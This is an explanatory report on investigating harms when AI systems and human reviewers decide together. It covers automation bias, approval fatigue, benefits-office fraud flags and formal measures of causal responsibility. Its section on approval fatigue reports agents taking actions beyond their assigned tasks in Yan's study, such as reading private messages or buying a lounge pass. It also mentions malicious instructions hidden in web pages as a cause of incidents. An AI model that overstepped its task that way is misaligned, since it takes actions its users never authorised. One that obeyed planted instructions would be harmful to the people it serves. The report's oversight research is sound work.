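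The people and the language model that rated these decisions knew each patient's final diagnosis, which helped them recognise dangers. To limit hindsight, the language model had instructions to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time, accept any defensible alternative, and not penalise a system for missing a diagnosis that the evidence didn't yet support. Any finding of moderate or severe potential harm also needed a credible consequence for that patient. Similar rules would suit an expert who assesses the caseworker's decision. But fresh caseworkers stand in for the original one, so they shouldn't know the outcome.

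The results also show why a process should not be judged by how it ended. Of the hospital cases in which a system reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential for harm.

### Agents that take many steps between approvals

An AI agent may take dozens of steps between one human approval and the next. Suppose a benefits office uses an agent that reads a claimant's earnings record at step 5, wrongly concludes at step 20 that the claimant has a full-time job, and asks a caseworker at step 40 for permission to suspend the payment. Step 40 is the caseworker's last chance to prevent the harm, but how real that chance is depends on whether the request mentions the earnings record or only the conclusion. The timeline therefore needs to show what the agent did since the last approval and how much of it the caseworker could see.

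In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose what organisations should report and keep so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. They divide possible causes into features of the system, such as its training data; features of its surroundings, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page; and errors in the agent's processing, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and information about the tools it used. The paper distinguishes what an incident report should include from what developers and deployers should keep and hand over on request. This is sensible because a full log may contain private data that doesn't belong in a widely shared report, but it works only if the organisation keeps the log until someone asks for it.

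Even with a full log, finding the step that went wrong is hard. In early benchmarks, starting with Who&When in 2025, a model named the decisive step in a failed run, and its answer was compared with a label. The models had low accuracy, and the labels were debatable. Naagarajan and Streif showed in 2026 that on existing tests, always naming the last step would be right 67% to 96% of the time. Other researchers began to check a diagnosis by changing the suspected step and letting the agent continue.

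*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) turned this into a benchmark, using a simulated retailer's back office in which agents handled refunds, product recalls and stock. The simulation could return to its exact state before any step. The benchmark contains 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, in which restarting the agents from their first irreversible action seldom fixed the failure. A second model, the diagnoser, read the whole run and was told that it had failed, but not why. It then chose one step and one replacement action, and the original agent continued from that point five times without the diagnoser's help.

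Agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without any help, so the researchers also replayed the original action five times from the same step, as a placebo. Their score is:

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The placebo, which replayed the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, led to success 27.7% of the time. Without this comparison, a useless diagnosis would have received credit for those recoveries.

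The best of the 13 diagnosers, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. The lowest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 32.3, but reached 47.4 when allowed to reason for longer. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired. When the researchers made one diagnoser always choose the last step, a shortcut that had scored well against labels, its score fell by 17.1 points.

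The results can be very sensitive to which action is changed. In one run, an agent handling compensation for late deliveries failed to send the customer a complete email. Nine diagnosers corrected the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five attempts, compared with one of five when the email was left unchanged. Another diagnoser changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent failed all five times. Without that change, it would have succeeded three times.

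An investigator should be cautious about relying on a single diagnosis. When Canale and Soulis ran the same diagnoser twice on all 62 failures, it chose the same step both times in only 74% of them. Its overall score barely changed, but its score on an individual failure changed by 21 points on average. The benchmark also covers only one simulated workplace, and 41 of the 62 failures came from one small model.

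Correcting a step can repair a run even if the error began elsewhere. In the hypothetical agent's run, correcting the earnings record at step 5 or rejecting the suspension at step 40 could protect the claimant. The first correction suggests a fault in the office's data and the second suggests a fault by the caseworker, so a high repair score doesn't establish which was responsible.

Rejecting the agent's decision may not prevent the harm, depending on what the agent does next. Chen and colleagues took 150 first errors by clinical AI systems and continued each case from the same point with different feedback. Rejecting the decision and asking the system to reconsider resolved 24.8% of the errors. Explaining the problem and the right action resolved 73.6%, but new potentially unsafe elements followed 30.2% of those corrections, compared with 19.7% of the plain rejections. An investigator who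 wants to know whether the caseworker could have prevented the harm should therefore replay what the agent would have done after a rejection. If the caseworker had only a "reject" button, the replay should not include the explanation an expert would have written.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission's report of 157 deaths and a Bloomberg report that Maven, the US military's AI-supported targeting system, had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), Maven's developer, Palantir, says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

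*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg the strike resulted from flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline mentions only the last of these causes.

These accounts differ in emphasis but could all be partly true. The software may have worked as designed and recommended a target based on old imagery, and a person may then have approved it. To choose between the accounts, an investigator would need to know the date of the imagery, what the analysts saw and how long they had to check it. The Pentagon may well have much of this evidence, since its investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review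 into Iran school strike*. It had not released its findings by 26 November, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

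## How human review fails, and how to detect it across many cases

The decision record in the invented benefits case shows that the caseworker confirmed a wrong flag after 11 seconds without opening the payslip, but not whether the flag changed the caseworker's mind. Someone who trusts red warnings too much, someone in a hurry and someone who would have suspected this claimant anyway can all leave the same record. To detect automation bias, an investigator has to compare what people decide after seeing the AI system's output with what they decide without it, and a single claim supplies only one of these decisions.

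An office can test whether the AI system's flag affects caseworkers' error rates by showing it to some caseworkers and hiding it from others at random, over many claims. Both groups then get equally hard claims on average, so if their error rates differ by more than chance would explain, the flag is the likely cause.

An office can also record each reviewer's judgement before showing them the AI system's flag, then see who changes their answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, did this with medical experts who estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, the experts changed their answer to agree with the AI system. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it made the resulting errors larger.

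The 7% probably understates how susceptible the experts were to wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right or the expert had already made a mistake. When wrong advice contradicted a correct judgement, experts must have changed their answer more than 7% of the time. Some experts might also have changed their minds on a second look without any advice, so a separate comparison group is still useful.

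### Experiments with wrong advice

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the benefits case. In 2025 the researchers gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US food assistance programme. A control group of 31 answered alone. The other 94 saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set at levels from 53% to 100%.

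The chatbots' suggestions raised caseworkers' average accuracy from 49% to 70%. But on the questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, the control group got 38% right, and seeing the wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. On easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer alone, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by about two-thirds. Even the least accurate chatbots raised average scores, so an office that looked only at averages would miss the harm on particular cases.

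The caseworkers could hardly tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. They said they followed about 70% of its suggestions, and this rate did not vary noticeably with its quality. They also ignored a lot of good advice. Even when the chatbot was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. They could not look anything up, and their normal job is to help people apply for benefits, not to rule on claims. Caseworkers handling real claims with access to a file might do better, or worse if they had only a minute to read it.

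Some of this deference may have little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made doctors less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human. However, in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) found that the label mattered. They gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, the error remaining in the experts' own marks was 22% larger if the score was labeled as coming from AI. This is worrying for claimants, because a wrong fraud flag is also too harsh.

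A mammography experiment published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023 found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI product did not exist, so these figures measure how radiologists responded to supposed AI advice under conditions that encouraged trust, rather than an error rate for hospitals.

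Evidence that experience protects reviewers from error is mixed. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, found that training level had a strong protective effect, but the sample was small. Among the caseworkers Gosciak and colleagues studied, years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy. In hiring, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that experienced recruiters performed worse than inexperienced ones when both had high-quality AI, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel". Experience may help people recognise errors but make them less inclined to look for them when the system is usually right.

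Hiring also shows why some failures are hard to detect one case at a time. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites an experiment in which about 60% of people who used a biased hiring algorithm failed to recognise the bias, even when the researchers explicitly asked about it. If a system ranks one group slightly too low, each rejection can look reasonable by itself, and only someone who compares many applicants is likely to notice the bias.

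These studies may exaggerate how badly professionals do at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who earned more by working fast and had no stake in the answers. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Lack of motivation may therefore explain part of the effect. But office staff with a demanding hourly target have much the same incentive to work fast as crowd workers do.

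The written reason in the invented office could add to the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

### Approval fatigue

People who supervise AI agents may have to approve dozens of actions in a row. Anthropic says that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of the agent's requests to run a command. Most of these commands are probably safe, and the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

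A better test is to plant wrong outputs, called seeded errors, and see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

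The decline suggests fatigue, although the testers who got through more than 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers were working on projects that were not their own, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing this kind of approval with an automated check that it sells. The rate could well be higher among developers protecting their own work.

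Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found much better results with everyday tasks. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

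Several differences could explain the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. Yan described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants were often reminded to stay alert. The two studies also count different things as errors. A command that would destroy data is plainly dangerous, but letting an agent phone the airport to confirm a flight is less obviously an error. In Yan, 88% of participants who had to review every action allowed that call, perhaps because they were glad to have it done.

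Being asked less often did not make people more careful. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18. When asked about the seven out-of-task actions, they approved 66.8%, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action individually. The most cautious people had already blocked some actions with "never", which would raise the approval rate for the remaining requests. But this selection cannot explain the whole difference, because the group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer out-of-task actions even when those blocked by "never" rules are counted. Participants in all groups said they felt in control.

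The content of a request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without its effect on the files, so even an attentive user could not have judged it properly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep a project moving, so an investigator should not read it as growing trust.

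A reviewer's visible activity is also weak evidence of review. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes faulty. Participants readily identified faults that made an automatic check fail, but they often missed faults in code that passed the checks, while remaining highly confident. Many had tested the code, but with generic tests that could not reveal the fault. In the benefits office, a caseworker might similarly open three documents but not the one showing the claimant's current earnings.

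### When reviewers depart from the system

Child protection provides some of the best evidence that people can use a risk score without simply obeying it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in the United States, in which teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For some families, chosen at random, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child going into foster care. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 21% lower where the score was available. The teams investigated no more families overall, but they focused more on children at risk of harm, without following the score mechanically.

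The social workers had several advantages over the invented caseworker. They saw details of the new allegation that the tool did not use, knew roughly what the score was based on, and discussed each family with colleagues. Their notes suggest that, because they had the score, they did not have to search through a family's history and could consider what had changed. But the trial measured whether the tool improved decisions in general, not how often teams noticed a wrong score.

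In a 2020 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a technical fault caused a child-welfare screening tool to display wrong scores. They found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. Because the fault was accidental, staff did not know their responses were being tested.

But departing from a score does not by itself show good judgement. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores*, found that caseworkers were unlikely to change their decisions to match a score. Caseworkers who disagreed with a score said that the algorithm put too much weight on past records and had no information about the context. That would be an excellent reason to reject the flag in the benefits case, but people could give it just as easily when the score was right. Arni and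 Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, ran a field experiment in public employment agencies and found that predictions of how long people would stay unemployed changed caseworkers' beliefs and effort, but not in the way the agencies intended.

In a medical trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes written with and without a chatbot's help and found no detectable sign that doctors had copied its content. That result leaves open whether the doctors would have noticed a wrong assessment.

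### What the benefits office can learn from 10,000 flags

Suppose the invented benefits office checks 10,000 flags against later evidence and finds that 400 were wrong. Its caseworkers had dealt with them like this:

| | Rejected | Confirmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Correct flags | 50 | 9,550 | 9,600 |
| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

Reviewers overrode 150 of 10,000 flags, an override rate of 1.5%. They caught 100 of the 400 incorrect flags, a catch rate of 25%. The other 50 overrides wrongly rejected correct flags. These were only 0.5% of the correct flags, but a third of all overrides.

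The override rate alone doesn't measure the quality of review. It would be 1.5% whether all 150 rejections were right or all were wrong. Knowing that 400 of the model's flags were wrong helps, because 150 rejections can catch at most 150 of them, so at least 250 must have got through. This comparison can show that caseworkers reject too few flags, but not that they reject the right ones, since an office with 400 wrong flags and 400 rejections might have caught none of the wrong flags.

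Agreement with the system has the same weakness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a parole experiment, measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI system's recommendations. In the benefits office, even a perfect reviewer would agree with 96% of the flags. A second opinion that agrees does not prove a decision correct. All eight GPT-4o configurations in Yorke's experiment gave the same answer on 191 of 1,199 questions where human coders had chosen a different one.

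The office's overall accuracy makes the problem even harder to see. The final decisions were right 96.5% of the time, which sounds excellent, but the suspensions would have been right 96% of the time without any reviewers.

To calculate the catch rate, the office has to know how many errors it missed, and relying on appeals makes review look better than it is. Suppose caseworkers caught 100 of 400 wrong flags, and only 60 of the other 300 claimants appealed successfully. The office would know of only 160 wrong flags and would report a catch rate of 62.5% instead of 25%. To avoid this, it should investigate a random sample of confirmed flags, including those nobody has complained about.

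### What the gap between 25% and 60% shows

The office also gives its caseworkers a randomly chosen set of claims to judge before they see any flag. They clear 60% of the claims that the model wrongly flags. At that rate, they would have cleared about 240 of the 400 wrongly flagged claims, instead of the 100 they did clear. So the files often contained enough evidence to clear the claimant, but something about normal review prevented caseworkers from using it. Hiding the flag would not solve the whole problem, because caseworkers would still have missed about 160 of these claims.

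The gap alone does not show what caused it. If caseworkers had two and a half minutes for each claim in the unaided set but only one minute in the normal queue, haste could explain much of the difference. A third group, working at the normal pace with the flags hidden, would help separate the effect of haste from that of the flags. The gap is also an average over many claims, so drawing conclusions from it about a single wrongful suspension requires a separate argument.

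Some of the gap may be reasonable. A caseworker who knows that 96% of flags are correct should need stronger evidence to reject one. Suppose they find a detail that is ten times as likely in an honest claim as in a fraudulent one. Among flagged claims, the odds that a claim is honest start at 4 to 96, so the detail raises them to 40 to 96, a 29% chance. If half of the claims in the unaided set were honest, the same detail would raise the chance to 91%. The caseworker could therefore sensibly clear the claim in the unaided set but doubt it if it were flagged. Still, a 29% chance of cutting off an honest claimant may be too high to justify a suspension, which is a good reason to let caseworkers ask for more evidence.

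The office should also check how much fraud its caseworkers clear when they work unaided. If they clear 960 of the 9,600 claims that the model rightly flags (10%), compared with 50 in normal review, part of their higher catch rate comes from being more lenient towards everyone. Readers would not see this if the office reported the catch rate without the wrongful overrides.

A small unaided set gives only a rough estimate. If it contains 500 flagged claims, about 20 of the flags will be wrong. Clearing 12 of those 20 gives the 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 78%. That suggests a real gap in this example, but the gap could be 15 points or 50. With 2,500 flagged claims and about 100 wrong flags, the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%. At two and a half minutes per claim, reviewing even the 500 flagged claims would take a caseworker around 21 hours, plus the time for the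 unflagged claims mixed in with them.

### Choosing measures and planting errors

Ghanem lists conditions for effective human review with an indicator for each, so an organisation can see when a condition fails. Nobody has tested the list as a whole, but most of it transfers easily from software security to the benefits office. The last column gives one way each indicator could mislead that office.

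| Condition | Ghanem's indicator | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Unaided catch rate on seeded errors | The seeded errors may be easier than real ones |
| Time | Median review time against the time available; length of the queue | Slow reviewers can still accept wrong flags |
| Information | Missing fields in decision records | A caseworker may not have read what the record contains |
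| Judgement before verdict | Share of decisions with an unaided judgement; how often it disagrees with the system | Either the caseworker or the model may be the one who is wrong |
| Vigilance | Catch rate on seeded errors over time; override rate against the system's error rate | Caseworkers may learn to recognise seeded cases, or reject the wrong flags |
| Organisational independence | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest | A separate team can still rely on the same outdated data |
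| Power to stop the system | Time taken to stop it in drills | Staff may be expecting the drill |

Review time is a poor substitute for the catch rate, though it is tempting to use because software records it automatically. Gosciak and colleagues' caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, although the suggestions greatly changed their answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A manager who saw only the times might conclude that review had become either better or more careless.

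The office can seed errors to test caseworkers on flags it knows are wrong. It could take honest claims from previous years, attach a false fraud flag to each and put them in the normal queue. The software would have to ensure that confirming one of these flags doesn't suspend a real payment. The office should tell caseworkers that it runs such tests, but not when.

The result depends largely on which errors the office plants and how many. If it plants only flags that contradict the first page of the file, caseworkers will look more careful than they are. If it plants too many, they will start to expect them. In several of the experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than the 4% in this example: 30% of the time in Dratsch's main set of mammograms and up to 47% in Gosciak and colleagues' worst case. Reviewers who rarely see an error may do worse than these studies suggest.

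Ghanem proposes a ratio for checking whether reviewers have particular trouble with the system's own mistakes:

miss rate on the system's own errors / miss rate on independently seeded errors

A ratio of 1 means reviewers miss the model's own errors and seeded errors equally often. In the benefits office, caseworkers miss 75% of the model's wrong flags. If they miss 50% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 1.5. One possible reason is that the model and the caseworkers rely on the same earnings record. An outdated entry misleads both, but caseworkers can check a random false flag against good data. A manager who looked only at the seeded errors would think the catch rate was 50%, twice the true rate of 25%.

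### Do oversight policies legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argued that the policies can make things worse, because a promise of human review reassures the public and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system. The agency or its supplier can then blame the reviewer when the system causes harm. Green would require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that their proposed oversight works.

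The benefits office example shows the strength of this argument, but also that it depends on a disputed fact, which is whether the office would have used the model without human review. Reviewers prevented 100 wrongful suspensions and missed 300. If the office would have used the model anyway, even this weak review reduced the harm. If officials approved the model only because a person would check every flag, the promise of review helped cause all 300 wrongful suspensions. Investigators might be able to tell which is true from the minutes of the meeting that approved the system, but not from catch rates.

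One reply is to improve review rather than give up on it. The lawyer Nanda Min Htin agrees in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that laws require a human to be present without ensuring that the human can oversee anything. Htin's proposals include having reviewers enter their reasoning before they see a score and training them on the system's failures. The unaided figure of 60% suggests that such changes could help the benefits office considerably. But at that rate the office would still miss 160 of the 400 wrong flags, so better review would not make the model's error rate acceptable if it wasn't already.

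Grimon and Mills estimate that social workers with the algorithm's score made better decisions than the algorithm would have made alone, which counts against any claim that human oversight never works. But their teams had discussions and information that the invented caseworker lacks. Success in one agency is little evidence that review would work in an office with a one-click button and a target of 60 cases an hour, so the result fits Green's demand for evidence about each proposed arrangement.

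Ghanem would move people to where they can do more good. Ghanem predicts, but has not tested, that when there are many decisions, carefully auditing a sample will catch more errors than approving each decision individually. On the benefits figures, the two methods catch about the same number. Reviewing 10,000 flags at 60 an hour takes about 167 hours. In that time, caseworkers could spend two and a half minutes on each of 4,000 flags, about 160 of which would be wrong. If they caught 60% of those, they would find 96, compared with 100 under the present system. The audit could catch more than the present system if the 4,000 were chosen by risk instead of at random, for example by concentrating on flags that rest on old records.

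The drawback is that no person would review the other 6,000 flags before they led to suspensions. For many claimants, losing a payment for even a few weeks is serious, so the office would need to delay those suspensions until it had stronger evidence. It would also have to stop telling claimants that a person reviews every decision. If the office prefers to keep that promise, it could publish the 25% catch rate alongside it.

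## Testing whether the model, the reviewer or the interaction made the difference

The investigator in the hypothetical benefits case now has a timeline, a rerun of the model and figures on how caseworkers usually behave. To find out what the suspension depended on, they can use a counterfactual test, which means working out whether the harm would still have happened if one element had been different.

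### Changing the output, the reviewer, or both

A joint decision has two obvious elements to change. The investigator can replace the model's output with a correct one, here no flag, and replace the caseworker's conduct with that of a careful caseworker. Suppose a careful caseworker would have opened the payslip and seen that the earnings record was out of date. The four combinations are then:

| | Actual caseworker | Careful caseworker |
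|---|---|---|
| Wrong flag | Suspension (what happened) | No suspension |
| Correct output | No suspension | No suspension |

Either change would have prevented the suspension, so the flag and the caseworker's conduct both made a difference. Other answers would point to other causes:

| Pattern | Wrong output, careful reviewer | Correct output, actual reviewer | Correct output, careful reviewer |
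|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| Reviewer error | No harm | Harm | No harm |
| Joint cause | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Either fault enough | Harm | Harm | No harm |
| Harm anyway | Harm | Harm | Harm |

The case would be a model error if the file had contained no payslip, because even a careful caseworker would have confirmed the flag. It would be a reviewer error if the caseworker had mixed up two claimants and would have suspended this one even without a flag. The claimant would have gone without money anyway if a computer fault had stopped all of that day's payments. When either of two faults is enough by itself, an investigator who changes one element at a time will find that neither made a difference, so the last column is worth working out even when the answer seems obvious.

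"Model error" is slightly misleading, because the test changes the output without identifying why it was wrong. In the invented example, the model flagged the claim because of an outdated record. To distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in its data, the investigator has to treat the record as a separate element.

The result depends even more on what "careful" means. If a careful caseworker is one who opens every document, the benefits case is one of joint causation. If it means one who is as careful as colleagues working at the same pace, the case probably looks like a model error instead, since 34 of the 40 fresh caseworkers in the invented replay also confirmed the flag. If it means one who always spots a wrong flag, the reviewer will be a cause of every wrongful suspension. "Careful reviewer" is therefore a standard for what reviewers ought to do, and the investigator should state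 that standard and its source before filling in the table. Whether it was reasonable to expect that much of this caseworker is a separate question.

Engineers who study traffic face the same choice. In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path. They compare the collision-free moves the pedestrian has left with those the pedestrian would have had if the robot had made the move that norms require, which they call the "move de rigueur". A robot that makes the required move has zero causal responsibility by definition. A robot that rolls straight at a pedestrian therefore scores zero if the norm is to keep a steady speed and direction, but above zero if the norm is to slow down for people ahead.

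### When either of two faults would have been enough

The hourly target is a third element in the benefits case. Suppose a wrong flag leads to a suspension if the caseworker is inattentive, or if the target leaves too little time to check the file, and that both were true that morning:

suspension = wrong flag AND (inattentive caseworker OR hourly target)

Under the manager's target, even an attentive caseworker would have run out of time and confirmed the flag. Without the target, this caseworker would still have confirmed it without looking. The caseworker and the manager can therefore each truthfully say that the suspension would have happened without them, and under the simple test only the flag counts as a cause. But changing both the target and the caseworker's behavior would have prevented the suspension.

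Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by letting the investigator change other elements first. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made a difference. But if five of the voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote would have been decisive. They define the degree of responsibility as:

1 / (*N* + 1)

An element's degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that element. Each voter for the winner has a degree of 1/6 after an 11–0 win and 1 after a 6–5 win.

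In the benefits case, the suspension already depends on the flag, so *N* is 0 and the flag's degree is 1. The suspension would depend on the caseworker's inattention if the office removed the target. That is one change, so *N* is 1 and the caseworker's degree is 1/2. The target's degree is 1/2 for the same reason. The three degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of responsibility.

The result depends on how the investigator describes the events. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, but his degree of responsibility is 0 in a model that includes the order of arrival. Suzy's is 1 or 1/2, depending on which hypothetical situations the model allows.

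The hourly target may be like Billy's rock. It can cause a wrongful suspension by cutting a check short, but the decision record shows that the caseworker clicked after 11 seconds without opening anything. If the caseworker never began a check, the target had nothing to cut short, and its degree of responsibility is 0. But if the target was the reason the caseworker had stopped checking flags, lifting it would have prevented the suspension by itself, and its degree would be 1. The target's degree can therefore be 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on how it affected the caseworker's checking.

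More replays could help choose between these descriptions. If 34 of 40 fresh caseworkers confirm the flag under the target and, say, 10 of another 40 confirm it without one, the target probably does more than cut checks short at the last moment. This caseworker might still have been inattentive under any conditions.

The degree of responsibility also doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate measure, the degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations a person thought possible before acting. In their example, one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

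### Dividing responsibility into shares

A court or an insurer may want shares that add up to 1. The usual method is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. The investigator adds the elements one at a time, in every possible order, and notes which one completes the harm. With three elements there are six orders:

| Order | Element that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| Flag, caseworker, target | Caseworker |
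| Flag, target, caseworker | Target |
| Caseworker, flag, target | Flag |
| Caseworker, target, flag | Flag |
| Target, flag, caseworker | Flag |
| Target, caseworker, flag | Flag |

The flag completes the harm in four of the six orders, and the caseworker and the target each complete it in one. The flag's share is therefore 2/3, and the caseworker and the target have 1/6 each.

Scaling the degrees of responsibility so that they add up to 1 would give 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 instead. The results differ because Chockler and Halpern use the fewest changes needed to make an element decisive, which is only one for the caseworker. The Shapley value is an average over all six orders, and the caseworker is decisive in only one of them. Both methods use the same facts about the office but measure different things.

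Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, first determine how much blame a group deserves and then divide it among the members using the Shapley value, which they show is the only method with a set of desirable properties. In their example, 100 people fish in a lake, and the fish die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so each can say that their own catch made no difference. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore judge the group by how hard it would have been to coordinate. The group deserves little blame if no two of them share a language, but a lot if one meeting would have been enough. The caseworker and the manager are in a similar position, and since they work in the same office, it would probably have been easy for them to discuss whether the target left enough time to check flags.

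Shapley shares also depend on who or what is on the list:

| Elements listed | Degrees of responsibility | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|
| Flag; caseworker; target | 1; 1/2; 1/2 | 2/3; 1/6; 1/6 |
| Flag; office (caseworker and target together) | 1; 1 | 1/2; 1/2 |
| Outdated record; model that ignores its age; caseworker; target | 1; 1; 1/2; 1/2 | 5/12; 5/12; 1/12; 1/12 |
| Flag; caseworker; target; one-click button (if it would also have been enough) | 1; 1/3; 1/3; 1/3 | 3/4; 1/12; 1/12; 1/12 |

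Listing the outdated record and the model separately cuts the caseworker's share from 1/6 to 1/12, although nothing about the caseworker has changed. The caseworker and the target have a combined share of 1/3 when listed separately but 1/2 when listed together as the office, so the office benefits from the longer list. The formula doesn't determine which list is right, so anyone who presents Shapley shares should also show how they change under other plausible lists.

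People's judgments about what caused a harm depend partly on which parties are considered. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged how far a human user and an AI system had caused a harm. When the system's developer was also included, they gave the user a smaller causal role but did not reduce the AI's.

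Some of the risk may be unavoidable, so that nobody is responsible for it. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two self-driving cars that crash at a snowy junction after neither brakes. If both had braked, the first would have had a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second a 0.6 chance, leaving a 0.12 chance of a crash. The paper therefore divides only the remaining 0.88 between the cars, giving 0.64 to the first and 0.24 to the second, because the first had the better chance of stopping. By the same logic, a caseworker who could do little to catch a wrong flag would get a smaller share than one with time and good information.

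### From rates to a single claim

The two-by-two test showed that the suspension depended on the model's output. It did not show an interaction failure, because an unflagged claim might never have reached the caseworker. To find one, the investigator has to ask whether *seeing* the flag changed the caseworker's judgment of a claim they would have reviewed anyway.

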